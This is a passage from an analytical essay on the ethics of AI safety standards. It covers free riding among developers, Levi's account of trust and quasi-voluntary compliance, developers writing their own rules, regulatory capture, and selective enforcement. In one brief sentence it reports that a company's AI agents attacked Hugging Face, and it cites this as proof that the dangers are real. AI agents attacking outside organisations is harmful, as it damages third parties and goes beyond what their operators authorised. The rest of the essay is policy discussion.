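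Simmons distinguishes accepting a benefit from merely receiving one. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects them with a drug that makes them cleverer, they have benefited but haven't accepted anything. Robert Nozick made a similar objection using the example of a neighbourhood that sets up a public entertainment system and assigns each resident a day to run it. He argued that a resident who has occasionally enjoyed the broadcasts does not owe a day's work. A developer that never joined a standard could likewise argue that it received the benefit of the public's trust in AI without accepting it, since it could hardly refuse.

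Defenders of fair play reply that some benefits are too important for this excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes a village that needs a fence against tigers. The fence protects everyone or no one, and it is worth far more to each villager than the wood it takes. Refusing to collect wood therefore seems unfair, even for a villager who never asked for a fence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, George Klosko, the leading defender of this view, requires that the benefit be worth the burden of providing it, that people can be presumed to want it, and that the scheme share burdens and benefits fairly. Preventing an engineered pandemic easily meets the first two conditions, but it is more doubtful whether AI standards meet the third.

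Even if a free rider acts unfairly, others may not be entitled to use force against it. Villagers who build a shared fence, for example, might have to put up with a neighbour who benefits from it without helping. But a developer without safeguards also endangers people, so a government can intervene to protect them whether or not the developer owes its competitors anything.

### What exploited compliers owe

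Under the principle of fair play, the four careful developers have a legitimate complaint against the fifth, but they still have obligations to one another. Hart thought people owe these obligations to the members who cooperate. If one of the four also drops its safeguard, it takes advantage of the other three, which have done nothing wrong.

Fair play no longer obliges a developer to keep a safeguard once all its competitors have dropped it, because the developer would not be taking advantage of anyone else's restraint. It still has a duty not to endanger the public. The principle is therefore most useful for the parts of a standard that require developers to share a burden, such as contributing to common tests or reporting incidents to competitors.

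Deciding how large each contribution should be also helps. Simmons suggests that people owe burdens in proportion to the benefits they receive. Suppose common tests cost $100 million a year and five developers earn $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion from frontier models. If they shared the cost in proportion to revenue, the largest would pay $40 million and the smallest $2 million. If each had to pay $20 million instead, the smallest would lose 1% of its revenue and the largest 0.05%, and the smallest would have a much better excuse for refusing. Tosi argues that nobody has a fair-play duty to submit to unfair rules. A basketball team needn't accept a smaller hoop than its opponents', but a less comfortable bus wouldn't give it the same complaint.

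### Trust, and the expectation that others must comply

Whether a developer keeps complying with a standard depends on its beliefs as well as its obligations. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) calls compliance "quasi-voluntary" when the law requires it but people comply out of confidence in the government and a sense of obligation. Paying taxes is a typical case. In her account, a trustworthy government keeps its promises, makes decisions fairly, and shows that it can and will punish free riders.

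Levi distinguishes three situations:

| What a person believes about the government | When the person complies |
|---|---|
| It is neither trustworthy nor legitimate | Only under coercion |
| It is trustworthy | If the government will make free riders comply |
| It is both trustworthy and legitimate | Without coercion or any assurance about others |

Suppose that of ten developers, three comply regardless, two comply only under coercion, and five stop complying if the regulator does nothing about those two. If the regulator does nothing, only three developers comply. If it forces the two to comply, all ten do, so coercing two companies gains the compliance of seven. Visibly failing to act against one powerful non-complier could lose just as much compliance.

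Levi admits that testing these three predictions directly would be extremely difficult, but she has historical evidence for the general idea. In the world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered for the army in large numbers, while French speakers resisted. They believed the government had broken its promises about their language, and they denied that it had the right to conscript them when nobody had invaded Canada. In her research on dockworkers' unions, members were more willing to make sacrifices for distant causes when they could vote on union decisions and hold their leaders to account. This suggests that developers and their staff would more readily accept a standard that required sacrifices if they had a say in it.

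The survey evidence is less conclusive. Levi, Audrey Sacks and Tom Tyler found signs of a "virtuous circle" in the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries. People who saw their government as competent and fair were more willing to pay taxes, which could help a government provide better services. But the survey recorded only what people said about paying, so it doesn't show whether they paid.

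Better performance doesn't always increase trust. Levi describes research in which rural people with poor services often trusted their government more than people with fairly good services did, apparently because they expected less. Similarly, developers that advertise high safety standards may lose more trust after a failure than developers that promised little.

Americans' trust in AI companies was already low before the incidents of 2026. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Most respondents had probably never heard of a safety framework, so the survey does not show whether non-compliance caused the distrust, but it suggests that neither the companies nor the government can count on much goodwill when a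 standard fails.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

It is easy to see why people distrust a company that writes its own rules, decides what they mean and changes them when it wants to. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI on legitimacy and five other qualities, using a scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost rated the US regulator's regime for medical devices adequate on legitimacy because manufacturers have to justify each device with evidence that qualified outsiders can review. The EU AI Act was rated strained because the elected representatives who passed it left much of the detail to technical bodies without the same democratic mandate. Rost rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers failing on legitimacy.

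Rost acknowledges that the leading developers have done more for safety than any law required, but objects that they define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results, while the people exposed to the risks have no way to challenge their decisions. These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. The verdict on voluntary commitments also looks somewhat too harsh now that SB 53 can make it illegal for a developer to break its own framework and some developers have agreed to admit embedded evaluators. But neither change stops a company from rewriting its rules.

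A rule that a company writes for itself is hardest to object to when it binds only that company. Competitors can't complain that Anthropic's framework is unfair to them, because it requires nothing of them. They can complain once company practice becomes the model for a law or an industry standard. The Cato Institute objects that smaller developers had no say in the White House Accord, although its terms may eventually govern them too.

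How far a developer can be excused for breaking a rule it had no say in depends on the rule. Someone who moves to a new town isn't entitled to drive drunk just because he had no vote on its traffic laws. A new developer likewise has no right to release a model that helps people build weapons, whoever wrote the rule against it. It has a much better case against a rule about how to organise its board or which auditors to hire, since other arrangements might protect the public equally well.

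The same complaint arises between countries. Rost notes that countries without nuclear weapons have long objected to a system that lets five powers keep them and forbids them to everyone else. If American companies and officials wrote a global AI standard that preserved their lead, Chinese developers could make a similar objection. That objection would give their government a respectable reason to stay out, even though it would not make their models any safer.

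### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Critics accuse the leading AI companies of using safety rules to burden their rivals. Tom's Hardware interviewed two of these critics, who both accept that the companies' safety concerns are sincere. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, argues that the companies are spending enormous sums with little to protect them from cheaper competitors. He warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that they called for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices.

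If audits and security cost every developer $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% at one that earns $500 million. The larger company could readily support the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety. A slowdown can also favour whichever developer is ahead when it begins.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. A company that mainly wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to support such an exemption, though it does not help a large open-weight developer.

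The leading companies have also accepted burdens that their rivals did not share. Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, and the limits Amodei wants Congress to impose would bind Anthropic too. OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, which shows that the dangers were not invented for marketing.

The timing that Loke finds suspicious fits both explanations, since a company would warn more loudly about open-weight models as they became more capable whether it sincerely feared them or feared losing customers to them. Wanting competitors to follow the same rules doesn't reveal a company's motive either, because a careful developer needs this to avoid falling behind and a cynical one might want it to raise competitors' costs.

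Examining the rule is therefore more useful than examining the motive. A requirement to show that a model won't help novices build biological weapons applies equally to everyone and leaves each developer free to choose its method. A requirement to keep every model on the developer's own servers would ban open-weight models. That ban might be justified for an extremely dangerous model, because nobody can recall the copies once the weights are public, but for a harmless model it would mainly protect the companies that sell access to closed models.

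Von Thun proposes that public authorities decide what safety means, and cites the EU AI Act as an example. This answers the objection that companies are writing rules for their rivals, but officials still depend on the companies for much of their information. The objection is more damaging when a leading company breaks or relaxes the rules it recommends to others. If a company wants its competitors to wait 60 days before using a new model for research but skips the wait itself, they have good evidence that the purpose of the rule was never safety.

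### Selective enforcement, open relaxation and rules on paper

A government can also damage a standard by enforcing it against some developers and not others. No regulator can pursue every breach, so how it chooses its cases matters. Suppose ten developers break a rule and the regulator has the staff for two cases. If it announces that it will start with the most dangerous models, the two developers it pursues have little reason to call the process unfair, even though the other eight were lucky. But if it picks two developers because they criticised the government, the rest will learn that political loyalty protects them better than adopting safeguards does.

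The Cato Institute sees this danger in the White House Accord and calls officials' wide freedom to impose sanctions "ripe for abuse". In Levi's terms, a government that abused this freedom would no longer look fair, so developers in her middle group would lose their reason to comply willingly, even while the government was punishing some free riders.

Enforcing a standard selectively for political reasons probably harms its legitimacy more than openly relaxing it does. A developer or regulator that openly lowers a requirement gives up protection, but everyone knows what the new rule is, and critics can demand the old one back. When enforcement targets the most dangerous cases, relaxation is probably more harmful, because uneven enforcement still protects people and shows that the rule has force, while relaxation implies that developers who complied didn't have to.

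A rule that is written down but not followed is likely to do the most harm in the long run, though it may at first seem better than a relaxed rule because it preserves public confidence in the standard. People act on that mistaken confidence. For example, a hospital might connect a model to its records because the developer promised constant monitoring that it no longer carries out. Anthropic avoided a version of this problem by openly replacing its pause commitment.

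When customers discover that a developer has broken a safety promise, they also have reason to doubt the promises it has kept. Suppose a developer has made ten promises, and customers think each is 95% likely to be kept. They then learn that one was broken for two years, and they can't inspect the others. If their confidence in each of the remaining nine falls to 70%, their estimate of the chance that all nine are being kept drops from about 63% to 4%, even if the developer has kept all nine. If the developer had announced two years earlier that it was dropping the one promise, customers would have had much less reason to doubt the rest.
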